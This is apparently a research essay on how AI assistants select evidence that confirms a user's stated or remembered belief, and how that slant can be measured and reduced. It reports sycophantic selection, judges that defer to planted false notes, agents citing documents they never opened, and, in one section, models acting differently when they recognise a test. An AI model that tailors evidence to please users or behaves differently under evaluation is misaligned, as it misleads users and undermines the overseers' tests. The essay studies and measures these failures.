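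Karadal and Keküllüoğlu looked for something similar in ChatGPT with GPT-4o. They gave it four statements typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers tended to match the politics the statements implied. Answers to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic persona mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Memories and custom instructions had similar effects. The answers differed partly in which considerations they raised, which is a kind of selection, but the study was small and qualitative and did not examine sources. CJR describes another small study, with 38 people, in which chatbots reflected users' political views back to them.

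Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of memory on questions with a right answer. In one test, the stored conversations contained a user's belief or preference that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.3% of the time without memory, and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven memory systems. The share of answers that followed the user's memory rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%.

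When the model received the full past conversations instead, this share was 32.7%, lower than with five of the seven systems. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also reports more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, and attributes much of the increase to the extraction step. This may be because a short note keeps the user's claim but drops context such as the assistant's correction.

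Another of the tests looked more directly at the selection of evidence. The past conversations contained both a user's preference, such as a favourite laptop, and verified facts favouring a different choice. With the model Qwen3-8B, the memory system LightMem retrieved only the preference in 89% of cases, and the model never answered correctly in those cases. LightMem may simply have been better at storing preferences than facts, so this doesn't mean that it favoured the user's side. A different system, A-Mem, always retrieved both, but the same model was still right only 25.9% of the time, so finding the contrary evidence was not enough, as with the search agents.

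When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the full conversations, a warning to use memory only where appropriate raised its accuracy on these conflicts by 31.6 points. But across the memory set-ups tested, the same warning lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the user's preferences should have counted.

### Does memory change which sources appear?

In April 2026, CJR noted that nobody had directly tested how personalization affects the news sources people see. Two later studies examined which sources AI systems cite, and their results seem at first to conflict.

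Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, collected 3,861 answers about the positions of American and Japanese political parties. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.5 with web search, and gave each a profile of a politically uninformed user, a well-informed conservative or a well-informed progressive. The profile made almost no difference to the types of publisher cited. The association between profile and publisher type, measured by Cramér's V (from 0 for none to 1 for complete), was about 0.02 in both countries. The association between model and publisher type was 0.33 in the United States and 0.25 in Japan.

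But these types were so broad that all news media counted as one, so an assistant could replace every left-leaning newspaper with a right-leaning one without affecting the result. The questions were also about what a party's position was, which leaves less room for the user's opinion than whether the party is right.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, directly measured the political leaning of the articles that models cited. Six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar placed a short memory about the user just before the question, with no instructions on how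 to use it. The study compared the resulting citations with those from matched trials without a memory, and included 3,000 trials in total.

| What the memory said about the user | Average change across the six models |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a particular publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources cited 33 to 39 points more often |
| Is a Republican | First three sources shifted to the right by 0.125 on a scale from −1 to +1 |
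| Is a Democrat | No clear shift (−0.035) |
| Distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election | First three sources shifted to the right by 0.123, and the article with the false claim was cited 6.3 points more often |
| Is a college professor, or a real estate broker | No significant shift |

A shift of 0.125 is equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. All six models leaned left without a memory, so for some of them the shift brought the citations closer to balance. The shift was still belief-confirming selection, because the available articles stayed the same and only the description of the user changed.

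The memory about distrust is the closest to our analyst's case, since it includes a hypothesis. Its effect on how often models cited the false article varied greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the article in 54% of answers with this memory and 24% without it, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. An answer may cite an article to refute it, so these rates don't measure endorsement.

The results for occupation suggest that a note about the analyst's suspicion may affect source selection more than a note about the analyst's job. Professors tend to be Democrats and real estate brokers Republicans, but the models did not detectably adjust their sources to match those leanings. But a job at a short seller might have more effect, because it is a stronger clue to someone's view of a company than either of those occupations is to someone's politics.

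Hagar's experiment is direct evidence that a remembered view can change which sources an assistant cites, even when the question and the search results stay the same. It doesn't measure the size of the effect in commercial products, whose memories are longer and less organized. The effect could be larger when the model writes its own queries, because the memory could then change the search results too. Hagar also classified articles by publisher, which is an imperfect guide to whether they support the user's view, because a right-leaning newspaper can print evidence against a Republican's view.

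The worry about the distrustful patient is still mostly extrapolated from Hagar's result on political news and from evidence that memory changes opinions, topics and factual answers. None of these studies gave an assistant a patient's stored distrust of a treatment and then checked which of a review's findings the summary left out.

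## What should an assistant show someone who already holds a view?

An assistant that ignores the analyst's suspicion still has to pick a few of the 400 files by some other standard. There are at least four candidates:

- **Equal space.** Each side gets the same amount of room.
- **Representative selection.** The summary has the same balance as the candidate pool.
- **Most diagnostic evidence.** The assistant shows the items whose likelihood ratios are farthest from 1, whichever way they point.
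- **The request as worded.** The assistant supplies exactly what the user asked for.

The table applies them to four people: someone who thinks recent global warming is natural, a voter who favours a higher minimum wage, a lawyer who wants the best case for a client, and our analyst, this time in a case where the company really is hiding losses.

| Standard | Global warming | Minimum wage | Lawyer | Analyst who is right |
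|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Half the answer argues for natural causes | Half for each side | Half the brief argues against the client | As many files clear the company as incriminate it |
| Representative selection | Whatever most of the collection supports | Whatever most of the collection supports | The same mix as the case file | Mostly incriminating files |
| Most diagnostic evidence | Measurements that separate the possible causes | The best studies of jobs and pay | The strongest evidence on both sides | The strongest files on both sides |
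| The request as worded | Evidence for natural causes, if the user asks for it | The voter's side, if the voter asks for it | The client's best evidence | Only incriminating files, if the analyst asks for signs of concealment |

### Equal space

Giving opposing views equal space does the most harm when the evidence strongly favors one of them, a problem journalists call false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, although climate scientists increasingly agreed on the first.

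Telling readers how many experts take each side doesn't fully solve the problem. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave all participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read comments from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts and distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a consensus.

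An evenly split summary can also mislead an analyst whose suspicion is right. Suppose thirteen of the twenty relevant files support the suspicion, seven count against it, and each file doubles or halves the odds as before. Reading all twenty would raise the analyst's confidence from 50% to 98%. A summary with three files from each side, taken at face value, would leave it at 50%.

Giving each side equal space works better for the minimum wage, because part of that dispute is about values. But someone still has to decide how many sides there are. A voter might want to raise the minimum wage, freeze it, abolish it or replace it with a wage subsidy, and an answer split equally between two positions would leave out at least two of these.

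### Representative selection

A representative selection avoids false balance only if the collection it comes from is sound. On global warming, a representative sample of articles from scientific journals would give the user a fair picture, but one drawn from sceptical blogs would reproduce their slant. Similarly, if the company had removed the incriminating files before handing over the rest, a representative summary of what remained would make the company look innocent.

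The standard also depends on what the assistant counts. Ten newspaper articles about one study of the minimum wage are only one piece of evidence. A small sample also understates the strength of the evidence, even when its proportions are right. If the assistant showed the analyst four supporting files and two contrary ones, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%, instead of 98%. The assistant could correct this by adding that thirteen of the twenty relevant files support the suspicion.

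### Most diagnostic evidence

In a short answer to a factual question, the most useful evidence is diagnostic, meaning it fits one explanation better than the others. For example, since the 1980s the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled. Greenhouse gases would produce this pattern and a brighter sun would not, so this finding is better evidence about the cause of warming than a long list of hot summers, which fit both explanations.

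But a summary of only the strongest evidence can support the opposite conclusion from the full set, because it leaves out weak items that together outweigh the strong ones. This can happen even if the assistant ignores the user's belief and judges every file correctly. Suppose the odds of hidden losses start at 1 to 1. One file multiplies them by 8, and six others each halve them. Together, the seven files bring the odds to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. A summary limited to the three most diagnostic files would include the strong one and two of the weak ones, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%.

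In practice, an assistant may estimate the likelihood ratios incorrectly. Asaad and colleagues found that a model's scores can depend on whose viewpoint it takes, so the bias could return when the assistant decides which evidence is strong. Likelihood ratios also can't settle questions of value. They can help a voter judge whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, but not how many lost jobs would be too many.

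### The request as worded

An assistant has the strongest reason to provide one-sided evidence when a lawyer asks for it, because the other side has its own lawyer and the judge hears both. But the lawyer also needs contrary evidence to prepare for the other side's arguments, and the American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to tell the court about binding legal authority against their client that their opponent has not disclosed. A one-sided brief with a private note on its weak points would serve the lawyer better than the brief alone.

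Under this standard, the analyst who is right reaches the correct conclusion only by luck. Asking for signs of concealment would have produced much the same summary if the company had been honest, as it did in the twenty-document case. The analyst would also be unprepared when the company's lawyers produced the auditor's letter.

Since each standard fails somewhere, an assistant could use them for different parts of the job. It can use the request to decide whether the user wants an argument or an assessment. For an assessment, it can lead with the most diagnostic evidence, then say how the rest of the pool divides and where the pool came from. Our analyst would read about the manager's email and the auditor's letter, learn that thirteen of the twenty relevant files support the suspicion, and see that the company had supplied them all. The assistant would give each side equal space only in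 disputes about values. This combination is based on the four cases, not on an experiment, and the assistant would still have to judge which kind of question it faces.

### Objections to showing contrary evidence

Many people will object to an assistant answering a question they didn't ask. The objection is persuasive when the user asks for one side. An adult who wants the case for a higher minimum wage can have it without the case against, and a brief note that the answer covers only one side is probably enough. The objection is much weaker when the user only mentions a belief. The analyst said, "I suspect that the company is hiding losses," and asked for a summary. An assistant that guesses the analyst wants incriminating files, and summarizes those, is also answering a question the analyst didn't ask.

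Contrary evidence is often worth including even when a reader has only five minutes. An analyst who has seen five incriminating files will seldom act differently because of a sixth, but the auditor's letter might change what they do next. Leung and Urminsky tested broader results and found that they need not make an answer longer or less useful.

Standard warnings are a weaker solution because people stop noticing them. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient. Users would probably also ignore a line at the end of every answer saying that other views exist. A specific statement, such as "The auditor confirmed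 that the write-down was in the right quarter," is harder to skip because it is about the company in question.

Developers might also overcorrect and produce an assistant that objects by habit. If it objects to every hypothesis, true or false, the user learns nothing from the mere fact that it objected. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, examples chosen to contradict the user helped less than random ones. The analyst who is right would waste time on weak objections or drop a sound suspicion. To avoid this, an assistant must be allowed to report that it looked for evidence against the hypothesis and found nothing strong, and it should say where it looked.

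Fear of strengthening a user's belief is a poor reason to leave out contrary evidence, since this backfire effect seems to be rare. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) found it among American conservatives, who, after reading a correction, became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. But *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. These experiments corrected specific factual claims, so they don't show that contrary evidence will change anyone's mind about a policy.

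A commercial objection may be harder to answer. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the disagreeable chatbots as the biased ones, so if a company offers a fair selection of evidence, its users may complain that the assistant has become slanted.

### OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reorganized it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec now has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

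Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should not tailor its answers to what it guesses will please the user. It may argue for one side on request but should be objective by default (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that comes close to the problem of the missing letter. The passage tells the model to look past the user's immediate wish and consider how they might react if they knew more, noticed "overlooked consequences" or had time to think. It also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The example is a user about to send an angry email, so it deals more with regrettable actions than with missing evidence. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have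 obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

Mowshowitz also considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025), had more specific rules on selection, and each leaves a gap:

- A model must not steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". But the rule concerns a model pursuing "an agenda of its own", whereas belief-confirming selection serves the user's view.
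- A model should give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". These can differ. A popular belief with little evidence behind it would deserve a lot of space by one measure and almost none by the other.
- Lying by omission means "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The auditor's letter would qualify if the model had read it and kept quiet, but not if the search never found it.
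- On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words the question. This is the rule that best fits our analyst, though it doesn't say whether two answers with different true facts break it.

The same version told the model to avoid false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view, and let users ask for an argument from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Developers could also tell the model to answer from one side, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know. In ChatGPT itself, however, the model was not supposed to let outside developers leave out information that users needed to form an informed opinion.

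The 2026 version adds guidance on how past conversations and memories should help a model understand what people intend and prefer. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use this context without letting it override the details of a request, and work it in silently or naturally where possible. Using context silently is sensible for a user's preferred language or reading level, but it is a disadvantage for a remembered suspicion, because the analyst can't tell whether the suspicion affected the choice of files.

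### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on specific rules than on considerations for Claude to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments about what to do". It says selective emphasis can be deceptive even when every statement is true. It asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested political questions, but not to invent balance where the evidence is clear. It does not count arguing one side at a user's request as lying.

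This would probably lead to sensible answers in the four cases: a plain statement about global warming, both sides of the minimum wage debate, a one-sided brief for the lawyer and a fair summary for the analyst. But the constitution forbids Claude from trying to create a false impression, and a one-sided search can create one unintentionally. Both companies' rules mainly govern what a model does with information it already has. They barely cover which queries it should write, how many results it should open or when it has searched enough for opposing evidence.

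### Tests of political even-handedness

Both companies have published tests of political bias, and these come closer to measuring selection. OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, counts one-sided coverage of contested topics as a fault, along with stating personal political opinions and amplifying a user's emotional language. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes that the company never defines bias. OpenAI has since added broader tests to measure how well models follow the Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe these tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

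Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that set the same task from opposite political viewpoints, such as arguing for the Democrats' health policies and for the Republicans'. A model counted as even-handed if it helped both sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met this standard in 94% of pairs but, on a separate measure, acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of cases.

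Some of these requests openly asked for one side, so the low second figure is not necessarily a fault. The gap still shows why even-handedness in this sense is not enough. An assistant could get a perfect score by giving suspicious analysts the manager's email and trusting ones the auditor's letter, because it would be equally helpful to both.

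## How can one-sided selection be measured?

Anthropic's test of even-handedness compared how well a model helped each side, but not which documents it showed them. A paired test can compare the documents too. The tester keeps the question and the available documents the same and changes only what the user says they believe. In our case, three users ask for the same summary, but one suspects that the company is hiding losses, another thinks the accounts are sound, and the third gives no view.

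In the pool of twenty relevant files, eight support the suspicion and twelve count against it. If each supporting file scores +1 and each contrary file scores −1, the pool's average score is (8 − 12) ÷ 20 = −0.2. In this example, the assistant shows each user five files.

| What the user says | Supporting files shown | Contrary files shown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I suspect that the company is hiding losses" | 4 | 1 | +0.6 |
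| "I think the accounts are sound" | 1 | 4 | −0.6 |
| No view | 2 | 3 | −0.2 |

The shift between the two stated views is 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2, out of a possible 2. When the user states no view, the selection matches the pool, so the slant comes from what the user said.

Measuring only the shift would not detect a filter that always returns five supporting files. Its results average +1 whatever the user says, so its shift is 0, but that average differs from the pool average by 1.2. A test also needs to measure the shift, because a tester who checked only the distance from the pool average when the user had no view would overlook the shift and pass the assistant in the table.

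Distance from the pool average is a fault only if the assistant should give a representative selection, which is one of several possible standards. Leading with the most diagnostic evidence might justify departing from −0.2, but not in opposite directions for two people who asked for the same summary.

One pair of selections is also weak evidence. If an assistant picked five files at random each time, two selections would differ by 1.2 or more about 6% of the time. A tester needs to run many questions, several times each.

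### Why "both sides present" is too easy to pass

A simpler test would check only whether a selection contains something from each side, as the one-sidedness measure in DeepTRACE does. All three selections in the table would pass, and so would about 95% of random selections of five files from this pool. A selection could also pass if its one contrary file were the weakest of the twelve. In Leung and Urminsky's study, ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the other side, but people's beliefs still followed the answers' slant.

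A check for contrary evidence would also have missed a failure that Xiao and Yu recorded. MiniMax M2.5's search results included a document supporting the right answer in about 75% of trials, whether or not the user had suggested a wrong answer. Yet the wrong suggestion lowered the model's accuracy by 21.5 points.

### Has anyone run the paired test?

No published benchmark seems to run the full test on realistic documents. The experiment by Xiao and Yu comes closest, because it keeps the question and documents the same while varying whether the user suggests a wrong answer, a right answer or none. They also measured whether each search returned more documents for the wrong answer or the right one. Without a suggestion, 40% of GPT-5.6 Luna's searches favored the wrong answer and 41% favored the right one. When the user suggested the wrong answer, 84% favored the wrong answer and 9% favored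 the right one. Claude Haiku 4.5's figures barely changed.

The detailed figures on evidence compare a wrong suggestion with no suggestion, so they don't measure the shift between two opposite views. The collections were also small. Each had three documents for each answer and some unrelated ones, and a typical document had 17 or 18 words. An archive of 400 company files would give an assistant many more ways to select evidence.

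Hagar's experiment with stored memories is similar to a paired test of citations, but it covered only five questions and scored articles by publisher.

Other tests change or measure something different. Li and colleagues wrote original, neutral and reversed versions of users' messages as examples for judging answers, but did not collect models' responses to them. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measures how a user's assumptions affect a model's answer, not its choice of evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) adds one misleading document while keeping the task and the truthful records fixed, so it changes the evidence but nothing about the user.

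Search engine researchers have been measuring the balance of results for longer. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) adapted measures of fair ranking to check whether each viewpoint gets its share of the results. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) uses a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means that supporting and opposing views balance, and gives more weight to results near the top. With these measures, the paired test could also account for the order of documents. But treating 0 as the ideal score means assuming that both sides deserve equal space, so a faithful sample of our pool would be penalized.

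### Estimating what the whole pool supports

The paired test requires a score for every document in the pool, but an auditor may have only the record of one search, with scores for the documents that the agent read. Xiao and colleagues developed Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS) for this case. It estimates the average score of the whole pool, which they call the candidate-pool target.

CESS starts by predicting every document's score from information available before the search. It then uses the documents the agent read to correct those predictions:

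estimate = m̄ + (1 ÷ K) × sum over rounds of (Y − m) ÷ (N × p × s)

Here m̄ is the average predicted score for the whole pool, N is the number of documents in the pool, and K is the maximum number of rounds. The agent reads one document per round. For the document read in a given round, Y is the actual score, m is the predicted score, and p is the probability that the agent would choose that document. The probability that the agent would continue as far as that round is s.

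Suppose an agent always reads five of our twenty files and may choose the same one twice. In each round, it has a 10% chance of choosing any particular supporting file and a 1-in-60 chance of choosing any particular contrary one. On average, four of its five choices support the suspicion, so the files it opens average +0.6. If every prediction is 0, each supporting choice adds 1 ÷ (20 × 0.1) = 0.5 to the sum, and each contrary choice adds −1 ÷ (20 × 1/60) = −3. Four supporting choices and one contrary one then give:

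estimate = (4 × 0.5 − 3) ÷ 5 = −0.2

This is the pool's true average. The contrary file counts six times as much as a supporting one because the agent was one-sixth as likely to choose it. The same weighting accounts for searches that stop early. If only half of searches would reach the fifth round, a document read in that round counts double.

Xiao and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average, even if the predictions are poor, as long as the recorded probabilities are correct and every document has some chance of selection. But the estimate from a single search can be far off. In about a third of searches, the agent in our example would choose five supporting files, and the estimate would be +0.5. CESS therefore moves the estimate part of the way back towards m̄ and keeps it between −1 and +1.

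If the agent could never have chosen some documents, no correction can recover their scores, so the method gives a range for the pool average. Suppose the agent could never have chosen four of the twenty files, and the other sixteen average −0.5. The pool average must then lie between −0.6, if all four count against the suspicion, and −0.2, if all four support it.

### Why the correction can't show what the search did

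A good correction removes the difference that the paired test measures. In our example, the suspicious analyst's files average +0.6 and the trusting analyst's average −0.6. A correct estimate of the pool is −0.2 for both, so the corrected estimates differ by 0, even though the search made the analysts' files differ by 1.2.

Xiao and colleagues prove this in general. If a method gives the pool's average, on average, under every way of searching, then for any two ways of searching:

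average difference between estimates = pool average − pool average = 0

Researchers can measure a search policy's effect only by changing the policy and comparing the documents the agent opens. Xiao and colleagues did this in 4,800 searches, replacing the agent's choice of documents with random choice, its decision about when to stop with a fixed ten rounds, or both. For a given question, the effect of document choice was fairly repeatable (about 0.68, where 1 is perfect), but the effect of the stopping decision was not (about 0.10). The difference between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the directly measured effect of document choice (0.24 and 0.27 for the two models tested).

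### How well the correction works

The main test used 200 questions from medical reviews, covering 3,169 studies in total. Two models searched for four rounds with the documents in three orders: original, supporting studies first, and opposing studies first. A second test used a public deep research agent on 36 debated claims. The table shows how far the estimates were, on average, from the pool's true average, and how much each estimate changed when the document order was reversed. Lower is better for both.

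| Method | Error, medical reviews | Effect of order, medical reviews | Error, public agent | Effect of order, public agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without the final adjustment | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the medical reviews, CESS reduced the error by 9.2% and the effect of order by 39.4% compared with averaging the documents read. With the public agent, the reductions were 60.1% and 87.2%. The agent's results are less impressive than they seem because they use only the first two documents of each search, which give a poor average, and because predictions made without reading anything had almost as small an error as CESS. CESS still misjudged which side the pool was on, or whether it was neutral, in 31% of cases.

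Moving any estimate towards a fixed guess makes it less sensitive to document order. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared CESS with a simpler method that moves estimates in this way. They tested 28 settings, with the two methods matched for accuracy. CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 settings and not detectably different in the other 18. When they matched the methods for sensitivity instead, CESS had the smaller error in 3 settings and the larger error in 10. The probability correction helps in some settings, but much of the benefit comes from the final adjustment.

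Xiao and colleagues used two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, the second of which also ran the public agent. Current assistants may search quite differently. CESS requires the probability of every choice, so an outside tester would struggle to use it on a commercial assistant. Even with the public agent, Xiao and colleagues had to replace the search tool to record these probabilities. They varied the search rules and the order of the documents but not the user's view, so their results don't show how much a user's stated suspicion changes a search.

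### Which evidence reaches the summary

An average gives every document equal weight, so an assistant's selection could match the pool's average and still leave out the auditor's letter. A tester can catch this by listing the strongest opposing documents in advance and measuring recall, the share of them that the assistant uses. In the company case, the list might contain the auditor's letter, the April revaluation and the board minutes. The three-sentence summary used none of them, so its recall would be 0.

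Recording recall at each step shows where evidence was lost. If the search found all three documents and the assistant opened two but mentioned none, the largest loss came at the writing step. The tester should also measure recall for the strongest supporting documents, because otherwise an assistant that always argued against the user would get a perfect score.

Citations don't reliably show what an assistant has read. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked 65 research reports from each of two models that could search the web. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna wrote mostly from short extracts in the search results, which may leave out qualifications in the full text.

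How much weight a summary gives to contrary evidence is harder to measure. Singha Roy and colleagues use one agent to find passages in the cited documents that support a claim and another to find passages that limit or contradict it. A model then scores the claim from 1 (reflects this evidence fairly) to 5 (badly misstates it). The share of claims scoring 3 or more ranged from 23% for GPT-5.6 Luna on one set of questions to 93% for Gemini Deep Research on another. But the method looks only at documents the report cites, so it can't detect when a report leaves out a letter entirely.

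Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare each claim with each document separately. They point out that common fact-checking measures count a claim as supported if any document supports it, even when others contradict it. Their alternative is:

conflict ratio = contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

For the claim that the company is hiding losses, the ratio for the whole pool is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. For the five supporting files alone, it is 0, the best possible score. To detect one-sided selection, a tester must therefore calculate the ratio from the whole pool, not from the documents the assistant retrieved.

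Counting which facts a summary includes can also miss a slant in its wording. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* had two models summarise 200 Swiss court rulings for different legal roles or for no role. The score was the share of favourable facts in the summary minus the share of unfavourable ones. In criminal cases, "favourable" meant favourable to the defence. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the score averaged 0.012 for the defence attorney, 0.001 for the prosecutor and 0.047 for no role. The choice of facts hardly differed between the opposing roles, and the summaries for no role favoured the defence most.

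People with legal training saw a much larger difference. They judged that all of the summaries OpenAI's o1 wrote for a defence attorney favoured the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of those it wrote for a prosecutor. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, since they told the defence attorney to argue for the client and the prosecutor to consider both sides. The result is also based on summaries of only ten cases.

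### What the reader believes afterwards

The most direct test is to give readers the summaries and ask how likely they think the hypothesis is. In the twenty-document case, someone who read every file would put the chance of hidden losses at about 6%, while someone who took five supporting files at face value would put it at 97%. The Brier score is the squared difference between such an estimate and the truth, so it heavily penalizes confidence in a wrong answer. If the company is honest, the first reader scores 0.06² ≈ 0.004 and the second scores 0.97² ≈ 0.94.

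Testers need to measure accuracy and confidence together, as Batista and Griffiths did in their number game, because becoming less confident helps a reader if the hypothesis is false but harms them if it is true. The test also needs questions whose answers the tester knows and the reader doesn't, such as old company cases that investigators later settled, so it would not work for disputes about values.

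### Who decides which side a document supports?

Every measure based on the direction of a document's evidence depends on how someone labeled that document. Xiao and Yu avoided this problem by generating the documents themselves, so they knew which answer each one supported. Real documents are harder to label. In the medical reviews that Xiao and colleagues used, a score shows whether a study reported an increase or a decrease in an outcome, not whether the change was good for patients. A score of 0 may mean that the study found no difference or that the direction of its result was uncertain.

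People often disagree about such labels. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, kappa for whether a summary was favourable was 0.47 in criminal cases and only 0.28 in private law. On the five-point scale of Singha Roy and colleagues, two people gave the same score to 58% of 73 claims. Their model judge gave the same score as one of those people on 56%, about as often as the other person did. But of the claims the model scored 3 or more, that person scored only 62% at 3 or more.

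Models seem to do better when they judge one document at a time. With this approach, Liu and colleagues correctly identified whether documents conflicted over a claim in 93% of 2,293 cases, though they missed about a tenth of the real conflicts. They examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the original data, so a model is not always wrong when it disagrees with a human label.

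Models do worse when they have to give one verdict on mixed evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested models on 150 claims that human annotators had marked as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer "conflicting", but a panel of three chose one side for 18.7% of the claims, and four other models chose one side for 21% to 48%. For the claim that face masks cause a lack of oxygen, the evidence contradicted the claim for healthy people but included a caution about some patients with lung disease. The panel rejected the claim with 96% confidence. The annotators' overall agreement was reasonable (a kappa of 0.62), but nobody has reported it separately for claims with conflicting evidence.

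It therefore seems safer to have a model label each document and then average the labels than to ask it whether a whole selection is balanced. The labels should be final before the paired test begins, so that the user's view can't affect them.

### Keeping the judge from taking sides

A model judge can favour a suggested answer too, even when it can check the facts itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges tools to inspect the work of other AI agents. They added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. When the two Claude judges switched from a right verdict to a wrong one, in most cases they had investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note.

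Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. These notes were about whether an agent had completed a task, not which side a document supported. Still, a tester has good reason not to tell the judge what the user believes, and the judge doesn't need to know this to label a document for or against a fixed claim.

Adding more AI models as judges helps less than adding independent judges would. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a study by Kohli in which nine leading models judged how pairs of texts were related. Because the models made similar mistakes, together they supplied about as much information as two independent judges. A few human labels may therefore be more useful than labels from several more models.

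### Duplicates in the pool

Duplicate evidence can distort the pool average that a tester uses as the standard. Suppose five of the eight supporting files repeat one informant's story. If the tester counts those five as one, the pool has four supporting files and twelve contrary ones, and its average falls from −0.2 to −0.5. An assistant that matched the original figure would overstate the case for hidden losses.

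The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to writing systematic reviews, tells medical reviewers to link all reports of one study and count them as a single study, while keeping useful details from each report. Models don't reliably do this. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims give too much weight to several papers from one trial, even when they can recognise that the papers are connected.

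Deleting every related document can discard useful information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) examines cases in which a second report from the same source adds some information, though less than an independent report would. The tester could give such a report a smaller weight, which the method of Xiao and colleagues allows if the tester sets the weights in advance.

### Models that notice the test

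A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well using the internal activity of any of the six models it examined. This does not show that the models act on that information.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They could make the model behave during tests as it did with real users by altering its internal activity, but outside testers usually can't do this with a commercial model.

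In a paired test, a model that recognised all three versions as tests might choose documents carefully in each, so its selections would shift less than in ordinary use. Testers can reduce this risk by using real archives and mentioning the suspicion in passing, as an analyst would. They should also send the opposite versions in separate conversations, since seeing both would reveal the purpose of the test.

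## How can an assistant be made to find evidence against the user's view?

If an assistant fails the paired test, its developer can change how it searches, rewrite its instructions or train it differently. Changes to the search need no new training, so a developer can add them to an existing model.

### Searching for a refutation

Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, describes a system that treats its own first answer as a hypothesis and then searches for evidence against it. In the company case, it would work like this:

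1. The system searches with the analyst's question, fetches a few files and drafts an answer, such as "The company is hiding losses."
2. A language model reads the question and the draft and writes "kill queries", which are searches for denials, retractions and anything else that might refute the draft. One might be "auditor confirms write-down in correct quarter".
3. The system runs these queries on the same 400 files.
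4. A smaller model estimates how likely each new passage is to contradict the draft. If any passage scores 50% or more, the draft counts as falsified.
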